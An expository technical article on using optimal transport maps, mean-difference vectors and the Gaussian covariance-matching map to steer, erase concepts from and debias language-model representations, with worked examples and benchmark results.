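# Optimal transport for steering, erasing and debiasing neural representations

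## Representations, concepts and the optimal transport problem

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one probability distribution into another while moving the probability mass as little as possible. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 in terms of moving soil. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to the vectors that a neural network computes internally. For example, they might move the vectors of toxic text onto those of harmless text so that the network writes less toxic text. A much simpler method, mean-difference steering, subtracts the average toxic vector from the average harmless vector and adds the result to every toxic vector. The main practical question is when a transport map works better than this single shift.

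### Texts as points

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of d numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). This list, called a representation or activation, is a point in d-dimensional space, where d is usually in the hundreds or thousands. A text has many such points, so a researcher has to choose one to represent it. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) used the last layer's vector at the last token for GPT-2 and Llama2-7b. These models process text from left to right, so only the vector at the last token depends on the whole text.

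In the simplest case, a concept is a binary property of a text, such as whether it is toxic or whether a biography is about a man or a woman. Running a few thousand labelled examples through the model produces a cloud of points for each label. We treat the two clouds as samples from a source distribution and a target distribution. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same set-up to a model's refusals and its compliant answers. Each cloud has a mean, a spread in every direction and a shape, all of which depend on which examples were collected.

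The examples are usually unpaired. Nobody has matched each toxic comment with a harmless one, so any correspondence between the clouds has to come from their geometry.

### Steering, erasure and debiasing

Steering changes representations while a model runs, so that its output shows more or less of a concept. A steering function moves the source cloud towards the target cloud and leaves the target cloud unchanged. This requires knowing which cloud a new input belongs to, but inputs have no labels at run time. For gender, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the label and moved only the points that it assigned to the source. The network predicted the label correctly for 96.8% of held-out biographies.

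Concept erasure instead aims to prevent a specified kind of classifier from predicting the concept from the edited representation. The edit may move both clouds. Erasure cannot simply replace steering for a concept like toxicity. Singh and colleagues point out that a model whose representations no longer separate toxic from harmless text may lose the ability to tell them apart, and could write toxic text more often. For gender, however, users often want the model to lose the distinction between genders.

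Debiasing concerns a model's decisions, such as a classifier's prediction of which of 28 professions a person has, based on a short biography. One measure of the classifier's bias is the gap in true positive rates between men and women, for example how much more often it correctly identifies male surgeons than female surgeons. Erasing gender from the representations may shrink this gap. Steering the representations of male biographies to match the distribution of female ones may also shrink it, because gender can't be predicted from the representations once the two distributions are the same. Another option is to adjust the predictions and leave the representations unchanged.

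### Monge's map and Kantorovich's plan

Write α for the source distribution and β for the target. Monge's problem asks for a function T that gives every source location one destination, in such a way that points drawn from α land with distribution β. Among all such functions it picks the one with the least average cost. With squared distance as the cost, the problem is

$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\alpha}\,\|x-T(x)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad T(x)\sim\beta .$$

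Squaring the distances favours several moderate moves over one long move when the average distance is the same. Suppose the source points are at 1 and 2 and the target points are at 2 and 3. We can move each point by 1, or leave the point at 2 where it is and move the other from 1 to 3. The average distance is 1 either way, but the average squared distance is 1 for the two short moves and 2 for the single long one.

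However, a function cannot split mass. If all the source mass is at 0 and the target has half its mass at −1 and half at +1, no function T can map one to the other, because T(0) is a single number. Even when suitable functions exist, there may be no best one. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) gives the example of a vertical segment where half the mass must go to a parallel segment on the left and half to one on the right. Functions that cut the segment into ever finer pieces and send them alternately left and right approach the lowest transport cost but never reach it.

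Leonid Kantorovich removed the difficulty in 1942 by replacing the function with a coupling, or transport plan: a joint distribution π(x, y) that says how much mass goes from x to y. For finite sets of points, π is a table of non-negative numbers whose row sums are the source masses and whose column sums are the target masses. Some plan always exists, because one can spread every source point over the whole target in proportion. For squared distance a cheapest plan always exists too. In the splitting example it sends half the mass each way, at a cost of 1. The square root of the lowest cost is the Wasserstein distance:

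$$W_2(\alpha,\beta)^2=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,\|x-y\|^2 .$$

W_2 is a distance in the ordinary sense. It is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also splits neatly. Let m_α and m_β be the two means, and let α⁰ and β⁰ be the same distributions slid so that both means sit at zero. Peyré proves that

$$W_2(\alpha,\beta)^2=\|m_\alpha-m_\beta\|^2+W_2(\alpha^0,\beta^0)^2 .$$

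Shifting the source by the difference of means removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The shift is therefore the optimal map when the centred clouds match. When they do not, the second term measures the remaining mismatch. Experiments are needed to determine whether that mismatch affects the model's output.

### Brenier's theorem

Kantorovich's plan may scatter one source point over many destinations, which is awkward for anyone who has to edit a single vector in a running model. Yann Brenier's theorem gives conditions under which this never happens. Suppose that both distributions have finite average squared length and that the source has a density, so that its mass is spread out smoothly enough for no single point or thin surface to carry any of it. Then, for squared distance, there is exactly one optimal plan, and a map produces it. The map is the gradient of a convex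 function:

$$T=\nabla\varphi,\qquad \varphi \text{ convex}.$$

Brenier published the result in 1987 and 1991, and *Five lectures on optimal transportation* (2010) credits several others with related results from around the same time.

Convexity follows from the squared-distance cost. Expanding the square gives ‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y, and the averages of the first two terms depend only on α and β. Minimising squared distance therefore amounts to maximising the average of x·y, as *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) puts it, which means matching points that lie in similar directions. In an optimal matching, reassigning destinations within any group of points cannot raise the total, so there is one convex function for which each destination y is a slope at its source point x. A convex function has a single slope at almost every point, and a source with a density puts no mass on the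 exceptions, so almost every x has one destination.

*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), by Peyré and Marco Cuturi, describes gradients of convex functions as the many-dimensional counterpart of increasing functions. For any two points x and x′,

$$\big(T(x)-T(x')\big)\cdot(x-x')\ge 0,$$

so the map never reverses the direction from one point to another. It also avoids needless turning. Rotate a perfectly round cloud about its centre and it lands on itself. The rotation meets Monge's constraint, yet it moves nearly every point for nothing, and the optimal map leaves the cloud where it was.

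The theorem does not cover real datasets, because a finite sample has no density. If the source and target samples have the same number of equally weighted points, some optimal plan is still a one-to-one pairing. But that pairing gives destinations only for points already in the sample, and a steering method must also map new inputs. Peyré also warns that real data rarely meet the further conditions that would make the optimal map smooth, and that the exact map may be unstable. Practical methods work around these problems by making assumptions about the shape of the point clouds or the form of the map, or by blurring the plan.

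### One dimension, worked through

On a line the solution is explicit: send each quantile of the source to the same quantile of the target. If F_α(x) is the fraction of source mass at or below x, then

$$T(x)=F_\beta^{-1}\big(F_\alpha(x)\big).$$

For two samples of equal size, one sorts both lists and matches smallest with smallest, second smallest with second smallest, and so on up.

If the source is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the optimal transport map is T(x) = 3 + 2x. It sends a point one standard deviation above the source mean to the point one standard deviation above the target mean, so 1 goes to 5. Mean-difference steering would use x + 3 instead. In many dimensions, the formula for T involves the full covariance matrices.

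| Source point | Quantile | Shift by 3 | Full transport, 3 + 2x | Transport at strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 16% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 84% | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 5 | 7 | 4.5 |

The shift matches the target's mean but leaves the standard deviation at 1 instead of 2. About 16% of the target lies below 1, compared with 2.3% of the shifted source. The squared transport distance between the original source and the target is 10, of which 9 comes from the difference in means and 1 from the difference in standard deviations. The shift removes only the part due to the means, so a squared distance of 1 remains.

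More than one map can turn this source into this target. The function 3 − 2x also does so, since a bell curve is symmetric, but it reverses the order of the points. Its transport cost is 18. If position along the line carries other information about the text, such as its formality, the flipped map scrambles that information, while the optimal map preserves the order.

Users often want less than the full effect. Partial transport moves each point a fraction t of the way along the straight line to its destination:

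$$T_t(x)=(1-t)\,x+t\,T(x).$$

At t = 0 nothing moves and at t = 1 the source becomes the target, so t serves as the steering strength. At t = 0.5 the example gives 1.5 + 1.5x, a bell curve with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5. A half-strength shift, x + 1.5, has the same mean but keeps the source's standard deviation of 1. Under an optimal map, each point moves the same fraction of the way to its destination, and at t = 0.5 the resulting distribution is halfway between the source and the target in W_2 distance. Moving half the points all the way and leaving the other half alone would instead produce a mixture of the source and the target.

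### Guardedness, and what "least movement" assumes

Erasure needs a test of success, and the usual one is guardedness. Fix a family of classifiers that includes the constant ones, which ignore the representation and always give the same answer. The representation guards the concept against that family if no member predicts the concept better than the best constant guess. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) gave an early version of the definition. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, generalised it. For a representation X, a label Z, a family V and a loss L that scores the errors, the condition reads

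$$\inf_{\eta\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[L(\eta(X),Z)\big]=\inf_{b}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(b,Z)\big],$$

where b runs over constant predictions. Linear guardedness is the case in which V contains every predictor of the form b + Wx and the equality holds for all convex losses, the logistic loss among them. *LEACE* proves that it holds exactly when all classes have the same mean.

By that standard the shift by 3 succeeds. A logistic regression trained on unlimited data to tell the shifted source from the target learns to output a constant. But the spreads still differ, so a classifier that uses each point's distance from 3 can label about 66% of points correctly when the classes are equally common. Even a single well-placed cut-off gets about 58%, which is possible because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar caution about ranking metrics, noting that some linear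 scores can still be informative when the means are equal. Full transport makes the two distributions identical, so no classifier can separate them.

Guardedness alone is easy to achieve. Mapping every representation to zero prevents any classifier from recovering anything, but it also removes the model's knowledge of the text. Methods therefore look for the smallest change that meets the constraint, in the hope that a small change does little damage. Abdullaev and colleagues call the optimal map the "least disruptive" way to align two distributions, and *LEACE* uses mean squared movement as its working definition of a small edit. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that there are many other natural ways to define a small edit.

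The claim that moving representations the least also does the least damage is an assumption about the network, not a result of optimal transport theory. Squared distance treats all directions alike, but later layers may ignore a long move in one direction and amplify a short one in another. The distance is also averaged over inputs, so a map with a small average can still badly damage particular inputs. *LEACE* provides some evidence for the assumption. It reports that, when its procedure removed part-of-speech information from language models, keeping the edits small preserved performance substantially better than other methods that met the same guardedness condition.

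## Shifting by the difference of means

Mean-difference steering is the baseline that a transport map must outperform. Computing the vector takes two averages and a subtraction, and applying it takes one addition per token. Several theorems support this choice of vector, but broad tests since 2024 have found that its effect is weak for many concepts and varies widely between inputs.

### Computing and adding the vector

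Activation Addition (ActAdd), an early version from 2023, uses a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It runs both prompts through the model, subtracts one activation from the other at a chosen layer, and adds the result at one token position while the model generates text, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), from 2024, averages the differences over many pairs and adds the result at every token position. Averaging makes the vectors more robust, according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026).

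CAA's pairs usually come from multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the wanted behaviour and once by the other letter. The researcher records the activations at those letters, h⁺ and h⁻. For N questions the vector is

$$\delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\big)=m_\beta-m_\alpha ,$$

where the target β is the cloud of activations with the wanted answer and the source α is the other cloud. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the same formula works for unpaired data. Pairs still help, because both members share a question and differences in topic cancel out. During generation each activation x becomes x + λδ, where λ is the steering strength. A negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

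The choice of layer matters. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer and settled on layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Mean-AcT, a simple transport method, instead adds a mean difference at every layer. A few hundred examples are enough for a stable direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, resampled their training data and found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely. With 200 to 500 examples, the cosine similarity between vectors from different samples was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

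### Equal means and linear classifiers

Shifting the source by δ gives both clouds the same mean, which is the exact condition for linear guardedness in *LEACE*.

Equal means are enough because of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The average output of any linear predictor b + Wx over a class is its output at the class mean. With a convex loss, the predictor's average loss on a class is therefore at least the loss from giving every member that average output. If the class means are equal, this output is the same for every class, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor.

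The converse uses calculus. With two classes and logistic loss, the best constant guess is p, the share of examples with label Z = 1. Now give the predictor a small weight on X. The gradient of the expected loss at zero weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-Z)\,X\big]=p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]\big).$$

If no linear predictor beats a constant one, this gradient must be zero, so both class means equal the overall mean. If the means differ, tilting the predictor slightly towards the mean of class 1 lowers the loss.

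### The smallest edit that equalises the means

Proposition 4.1 of Singh and colleagues covers maps that send each source point x to Wx + b and leave target points in place. Among those that equalise the means, the translation x + δ has the least average squared movement. The proof uses Lagrange multipliers to derive WΣ = Σ, where Σ is the source covariance, so W must be the identity if Σ has full rank.

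A shorter argument gives the same answer. Let D be the displacement of a source point. Any map that equalises the means has an average displacement of δ, so

$$\mathbb{E}\|D\|^2=\|\delta\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|D-\delta\|^2 .$$

The last term is zero only if every source point moves by exactly δ. This holds for any map, affine or not, so no nonlinear map can equalise the means with less movement than this shift.

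The proposition assumes that we know which inputs belong to the source. EleutherAI, the research group behind *LEACE*, found that if both classes may move and the labels are known, the edit with the smallest average squared movement shifts each class along δ to the overall mean. For two classes of equal size, each moves by half of δ, and the average squared movement is ‖δ‖²/4, compared with ‖δ‖²/2 when only one class moves. But an edit that depends on the label can add new information about the label to the data. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the shifted data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

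Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, start from pairs instead. They look for the single vector v that minimises the average squared distance between h⁻ + v and its partner h⁺. The answer is again δ, because the mean minimises squared error. Their theorem assumes that a single vector is the right kind of edit.

Shifting by the difference of means is the optimal transport map when the two distributions differ only in their means, so a more elaborate map cannot improve on it. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) states the best-known case, two Gaussian distributions with equal covariances.

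### A worst-case argument

Labels are often imperfect. Statements labelled true or false may contain human misconceptions, and the model may rely on a related concept that doesn't quite match the labels. In EleutherAI's *diff in means*, Belrose asks which direction is safest to add then. She assumes that the model computes its own version of a binary concept linearly, as η(x) = β·x + a, with β unknown. She also assumes that η predicts the labels better than any constant, under a convex loss that falls as the prediction moves towards the right label.

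It follows that β·δ > 0. Otherwise η would on average be no higher for examples with the concept than for those without it, and by Jensen's inequality a constant would predict the labels at least as well. Adding a positive multiple of δ therefore always raises η.

No other direction has this property. For example, suppose δ points along the first of two axes and we add u = (0.8, 0.6) instead. If β = (1, −2), then β·δ > 0, and Belrose proves that any such β, suitably rescaled, predicts the labels better than a constant. But β·u = −0.4, so adding u would move the model's output in the wrong direction.

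The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, so β·δ may be tiny. If β were known, adding a vector of the same length along β would have a larger effect. The argument also assumes that the representation is read linearly, but the layers after the edit are nonlinear.

### What a shift leaves unchanged

Adding the same vector to every source point preserves the distances between the points, so their spread, correlations and clusters stay the same.

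The method fails when the source and target differ only in their correlations. Suppose that both clouds have mean zero, and that two coordinates rise together in the source, while in the target one falls as the other rises. Then δ is zero and the shift does nothing, although a classifier that uses the product of the two coordinates can separate the clouds.

The shifts of different clusters can cancel in the same way. On a line, half the toxic texts might be insults at 0 and half threats at 10, while half the harmless texts are at 2 and half at 8. Both means are 5, so δ is zero again. The optimal map moves the insults up by 2 and the threats down by 2.

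Real data can show a milder version of this. When Singh and colleagues shifted male biographies onto the female mean, the typical gap in true positive rates across professions fell from 0.168 to 0.094 for GPT-2, but only from 0.143 to 0.139 for Llama2-7b. Matching the overall means doesn't necessarily match the means within each profession, because the difference between male and female surgeons may not be the same vector as the difference between male and female teachers.

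### Performance on benchmarks

The broadest test is *AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues. It covers 500 concepts, two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 144 training examples per concept. In the detection task, each method scores passages for a concept, and the measure is AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method tries to bring the concept into the answer. A language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any grade is low. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths per concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

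| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but at steering it scored only about a quarter as well as asking the model to include the concept. The linear probe, a trained classifier, detected concepts equally well and steered even worse. So a direction that separates two sets of representations doesn't necessarily control the output. Increasing the steering strength didn't solve the problem, because it made the model worse at following the instruction with every method.

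The lead over sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many separate features) is less certain. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose the features and scored close to the 0.615 average that *AxBench* reports for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. However, they tested different concepts and layers from *AxBench*, and prompting still scored higher.

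Im and Li compared ways of computing the steering vector on seven behaviours of a Llama chat model, choosing the strength for each method on separate validation data. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference produced the highest average probability of the wanted answer for all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, this probability was 86%, compared with 79% for a classifier's weights and 64% for the first principal component of the differences. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, which may be almost at right angles to the concept's direction. In free-form answers, graded by GPT-4 from 1 to 10, the mean difference scored best on only four of the seven behaviours, and for five behaviours the scores for steering towards and away from the behaviour differed by less than one point.

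The method seems to work better for reducing toxicity. Makarov found that shifting by the mean difference at strength 3 reduced the toxicity of text from Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B by 76 to 85%.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

CAA adds its vector to every input, including those that need no change. Im and Li looked separately at questions where the model already preferred the wanted answer. The shift lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it for all seven. One plausible reason is that these activations start near the target cloud and the shift carries them past it. The map in Proposition 4.1 leaves them unchanged, but using it requires identifying them first. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists several newer methods that adapt the steering strength instead.

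Tan and colleagues measured the effect question by question on 40 datasets of behaviours and opinions. They took the model's score for the wanted answer minus its score for the other answer, and recorded how this margin changed as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5. On several datasets the margin moved the wrong way for nearly half of the questions. The answer format was part of the cause. Although the researchers had randomised which letter marked the wanted answer, many vectors worked better when that letter was "A", and others when it was "B". A shift that raises the score of "A" on every question would produce this pattern, since it would help where "A" is the wanted answer and hurt where it isn't. Vectors also tended to work less well when the test prompt contained instructions absent during training.

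Braun and colleagues repeated the measurement on 36 datasets with Llama2-7B-Chat. About a third of all questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Rewriting the training prompts in seven styles made little difference to performance, even though some of the resulting vectors were almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.07). A follow-up thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports the same pattern.

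Steering worked better when the individual differences h⁺ − h⁻ pointed in similar directions and when the two clouds overlapped little along δ. The differences may point in different directions because parts of the source need different displacements, which a transport map can provide. It could equally be that the examples don't share a concept, in which case a better map between the clouds would not help. Braun and colleagues tested only constant shifts and were unsure whether their findings would apply to methods that also multiply the activation by a matrix, such as the covariance-matching map of Singh and colleagues.

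## Matching means and covariances: the Gaussian map

Adding the same vector to every representation shifts their mean but leaves their covariance unchanged. The Gaussian map can change both, because it multiplies each representation by a matrix before adding a vector. It gives the source representations the target's mean and covariance with the smallest possible average squared movement. Singh and colleagues derived it as a steering method in 2024 and named it MiMiC, for Minimally Modified Counterfactuals. Statisticians had found the formula in the early 1980s.

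### Deriving the matrix

Let S be the covariance matrix of the source and R that of the target. The diagonal of a covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. An affine map that gets the mean right has the form

$$T(x)=m_\beta+A\,(x-m_\alpha).$$

The mapped points have covariance ASAᵀ, so the matrix A must satisfy ASAᵀ = R.

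Many matrices do, but by Brenier's theorem the optimal map is the gradient of a convex function. An affine map is such a gradient exactly when its matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. A matrix of this kind stretches or compresses space along a set of perpendicular axes without reversing any of them. If A is symmetric, the condition becomes ASA = R. Now multiply both sides, from the left and from the right, by S^(1/2), the symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues whose square is S:

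$$\big(S^{1/2}A\,S^{1/2}\big)^2=S^{1/2}R\,S^{1/2}.$$

The matrix on the right has only one symmetric square root without negative eigenvalues. Taking that root and undoing the multiplication by S^(1/2) gives

$$A=S^{-1/2}\big(S^{1/2}R\,S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}S^{-1/2}.$$

In one dimension, A is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's, which gives the map 3 + 2x from the earlier example. If the two covariances are equal, A is the identity and the Gaussian map is the mean-difference shift.

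The formula divides by the spread of the source, so the source must vary in every direction. A covariance matrix computed from fewer examples than dimensions never meets this condition, and even a larger sample may give a poor estimate of the directions in which the source varies little.

### The cost, and why no map is cheaper

The average squared movement under the Gaussian map is

$$\|m_\alpha-m_\beta\|^2+\operatorname{tr}S+\operatorname{tr}R-2\operatorname{tr}\big(S^{1/2}R\,S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2},$$

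where the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The three trace terms together form the Bures term, written B(S, R)² below. Its square root is a distance between covariance matrices, which Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, also trace to quantum information theory. When S and R have the same axes, the Bures term is the sum of the squared differences between the standard deviations along those axes.

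Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, published this cost formula for Gaussians. Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982), in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*, independently solved the same problem. They asked how strongly two random vectors can vary together when each has a fixed covariance matrix, and their solution did not assume that the vectors were Gaussian.

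A short version of their argument shows why the Gaussian map is the cheapest. Take any transport plan whose destinations have the target's mean and covariance. Let x be a source point and y its destination, each measured from the mean of its own cloud, and assume that the target varies in every direction too, so that A has an inverse. The squared length ‖A^(1/2)x − A^(−1/2)y‖² cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

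$$2\,x\cdot y\;\le\;x\cdot Ax+y\cdot A^{-1}y .$$

The right-hand side averages tr(AS) + tr(A⁻¹R), which equals 2 tr(AS) for every plan because R = ASA. The average of x·y therefore cannot exceed tr(AS). The Gaussian map reaches this limit because y = Ax makes the squared length zero for every point. The plan with the least movement is the one with the highest average of x·y, so no other plan or map, even a nonlinear one, can match the target's mean and covariance with less movement than the Gaussian map.

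### Other matrices with the same effect

The matrices that turn covariance S into covariance R are exactly those of the form

$$A_U=R^{1/2}\,U\,S^{-1/2},$$

where U is a rotation or a reflection. Multiplying by S^(−1/2) makes the source cloud round, with variance 1 in every direction. U then turns or flips the round cloud, which leaves its covariance as it was, and R^(1/2) stretches the result into the shape of the target. There is a great deal of freedom in U: in 1,000 dimensions, a rotation has 499,500 independent angles.

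Optimal transport removes this freedom by requiring the least movement. Bhatia and colleagues show that the best U brings R^(1/2)U as close as possible to S^(1/2). Finding this U is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and the resulting matrix is given by the formula above. Abdullaev and colleagues describe it as the only positive definite matrix that satisfies the covariance condition.

Singh and colleagues reached the same matrix by minimising average squared movement subject to equal means and covariances (their Proposition 4.2). Older proofs confirm the formula, but in their appendix, Singh and colleagues wrongly describe the objective as irrelevant. Every choice of U meets the constraints, so the constraints alone don't determine the matrix.

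### A two-dimensional example

Suppose both clouds have mean zero and variance 1 in each of two coordinates. In the source the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, and in the target a correlation of −0.8:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The source is a narrow ellipse along the rising diagonal, with variance 1.8 in that direction and 0.2 across it. The target is the same ellipse along the falling diagonal. The two means are equal, as in the earlier example of opposite correlations, so mean-difference steering does nothing. If both clouds are Gaussian and equally common, a classifier can still label about 80% of points correctly by checking whether the two coordinates have the same sign.

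Both ellipses have the two diagonals as their axes, so A only has to correct the standard deviation along each. Along the rising diagonal it multiplies by √(0.2/1.8) = 1/3, and along the falling diagonal by √(1.8/0.2) = 3. In the original coordinates, that is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}5/3&-4/3\\-4/3&5/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average squared movement is (1 − 1/3)² × 1.8 = 0.8 along the rising diagonal and (1 − 3)² × 0.2 = 0.8 along the falling one, 1.6 in total. Several other maps match the covariance as well:

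| Map | Matches the covariance? | Average squared movement | (1, 1) goes to | (1, −1) goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference shift | No | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Gaussian map, A | Yes | 1.6 | (1/3, 1/3) | (3, −3) |
| Flip the second coordinate | Yes | 4 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | Yes | 4 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gaussian map reversed, −A | Yes | 6.4 | (−1/3, −1/3) | (−3, 3) |

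The Gaussian map moves (1, −1) further than the flip does. But a Gaussian source is about 85 times as dense at (1, 1) as at (1, −1), so moving common points a little and rare points a lot gives a smaller average squared distance. An input that is unusual for the source can therefore be moved a long way.

The choice of matrix matters even more at partial strength. At strength 0.5, the Gaussian map gives both coordinates a variance of 0.8 and removes their correlation. The flip at strength 0.5 sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0), which erases the second coordinate, although the flip loses no information at full strength.

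### Earlier use in image style transfer

Image style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of another image, such as a painting. One family of methods uses an encoder network to turn each image into a grid of feature vectors, which form a cloud. These methods move the photograph's cloud onto the painting's, then use a decoder network to turn the result back into an image. *Wasserstein Style Transfer* (Mroueh, 2019) uses the Gaussian map to move the photograph's cloud and shows that two popular methods approximate this map.

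The whitening and colouring transform uses the matrix R^(1/2)S^(−1/2), which is A_U without any rotation. It matches the covariance, but Mroueh points out that it is optimal only when S and R commute, meaning that the two clouds share a set of axes. Suppose instead that the source has a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 1 vertically, and that the target is the same ellipse turned by 45 degrees. The transform then moves points by a mean squared distance of 1.00, compared with about 0.94 for the Gaussian map and 2.93 for simply turning the cloud by 45 degrees.

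Adaptive instance normalisation treats each coordinate separately, subtracting the source mean, rescaling to the target's standard deviation and adding the target mean. This is the Gaussian map for clouds whose coordinates are uncorrelated. It uses far fewer parameters than a full matrix, but it ignores correlations. In the two-dimensional example above, it moves no points because both coordinates already have the target mean and variance.

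Users of both methods also blended the original features with the transformed ones to keep more of the photograph's content. Mroueh justifies this by noting that moving each feature vector a fraction t of the way along the optimal map produces the distribution that minimises a weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances, with weight 1 − t on the distance to the photograph's features and t on the distance to the painting's. Steering strength in language models has the same interpretation when the map is optimal.

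### Gaussian clouds and other clouds

A mean and a covariance matrix completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the Gaussian map turns the source into the target if both clouds are Gaussian. Real representations are not exactly Gaussian, but the map still matches their means and covariances at the lowest possible transport cost. Other features of the distributions may still differ.

In 1984, Knott and Smith proved a more general result in *On the Optimal Mapping of Distributions*, which gives the Gaussian map as a "simple example". If a map is smooth and invertible, and its matrix of derivatives is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues at any point, then no other plan turns the source into the map's output distribution with less movement, whatever the shape of the source. The Gaussian map therefore produces its output distribution with the least possible movement, but that distribution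 may differ from the target.

The cost of the Gaussian map also gives a lower bound on the transport distance between any two distributions:

$$W_2(\alpha,\beta)^2\;\ge\;\|m_\alpha-m_\beta\|^2+B(S,R)^2 .$$

The bound holds because a plan that reaches the target must at least match its mean and covariance. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, show that equality holds if and only if the Gaussian map carries the source exactly onto the target. Gaussians meet this condition, as do some non-Gaussian distributions. In the earlier example of insults and threats on a line, the source has a standard deviation of 5 and the target one of 3. The Gaussian map is 5 + 0.6(x − 5), which sends the insults from 0 to 2 and the threats from 10 to 8. A single matrix can therefore handle clustered data when the same linear map works for every cluster.

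Two distributions can also differ even when their means and covariances match. Suppose the source is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target has half its mass at −1 and half at +1. The target also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the Gaussian map leaves every point in place. The lower bound on the squared transport distance is zero, while the true value is about 0.40. Checking whether a point lies exactly at −1 or +1 separates the two distributions without error.

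Neural networks can exploit such differences. Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on data whose classes had equal means and covariances, and some modern architectures still learned the classes after enough training.

### Bias by neighbours

Representations may go on clustering by gender after an edit has defeated every linear classifier, as Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg observed in 2019. They called this bias by neighbours. Singh and colleagues define an average version of it. Let X and X′ be two independent points from the source and Y a point from the target. The expected bias by neighbours is

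$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|^2-\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2\,\Big| .$$

It is zero when source points are, on average, as far from each other as they are from target points.

Their Proposition 4.3 states that the Gaussian map makes this quantity zero for any distributions with finite means and covariances. The proof uses the fact that the average squared distance between two independent random vectors is the squared distance between their means plus the traces of their covariance matrices. This holds because the deviations from the means are independent, so their inner product averages to zero. After the Gaussian map, the source has the same mean and covariance as the target. If R is that covariance, the average squared distance between two mapped source points is 2 tr R. The average between a mapped source point and a target point is also 2 tr R, so the difference is zero.

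The same fact gives the value before any edit:

$$\big|\operatorname{tr}S-\operatorname{tr}R-\|m_\alpha-m_\beta\|^2\big| .$$

A mean-difference shift removes the squared distance between the means and leaves |tr S − tr R|. Reaching zero therefore requires only equal means and equal total variance. Shifting the source and then rescaling it by a single number would achieve this without correcting any correlation.

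This makes the guarantee rather weak. In the two-dimensional example, the means are equal and both covariance matrices have trace 2, so the expected bias by neighbours is zero before any edit. Yet comparing the signs of the two coordinates correctly classifies about 80% of the points.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that local neighbourhoods may still carry the concept. The average squared distance is taken over all pairs of points, most of which are far apart, so it reveals little about a point's closest neighbours. In the earlier example of the bell curve and the target at −1 and +1, the average is 2 both within the source and between the clouds, but the nearest neighbours of any target point are other target points at the same place.

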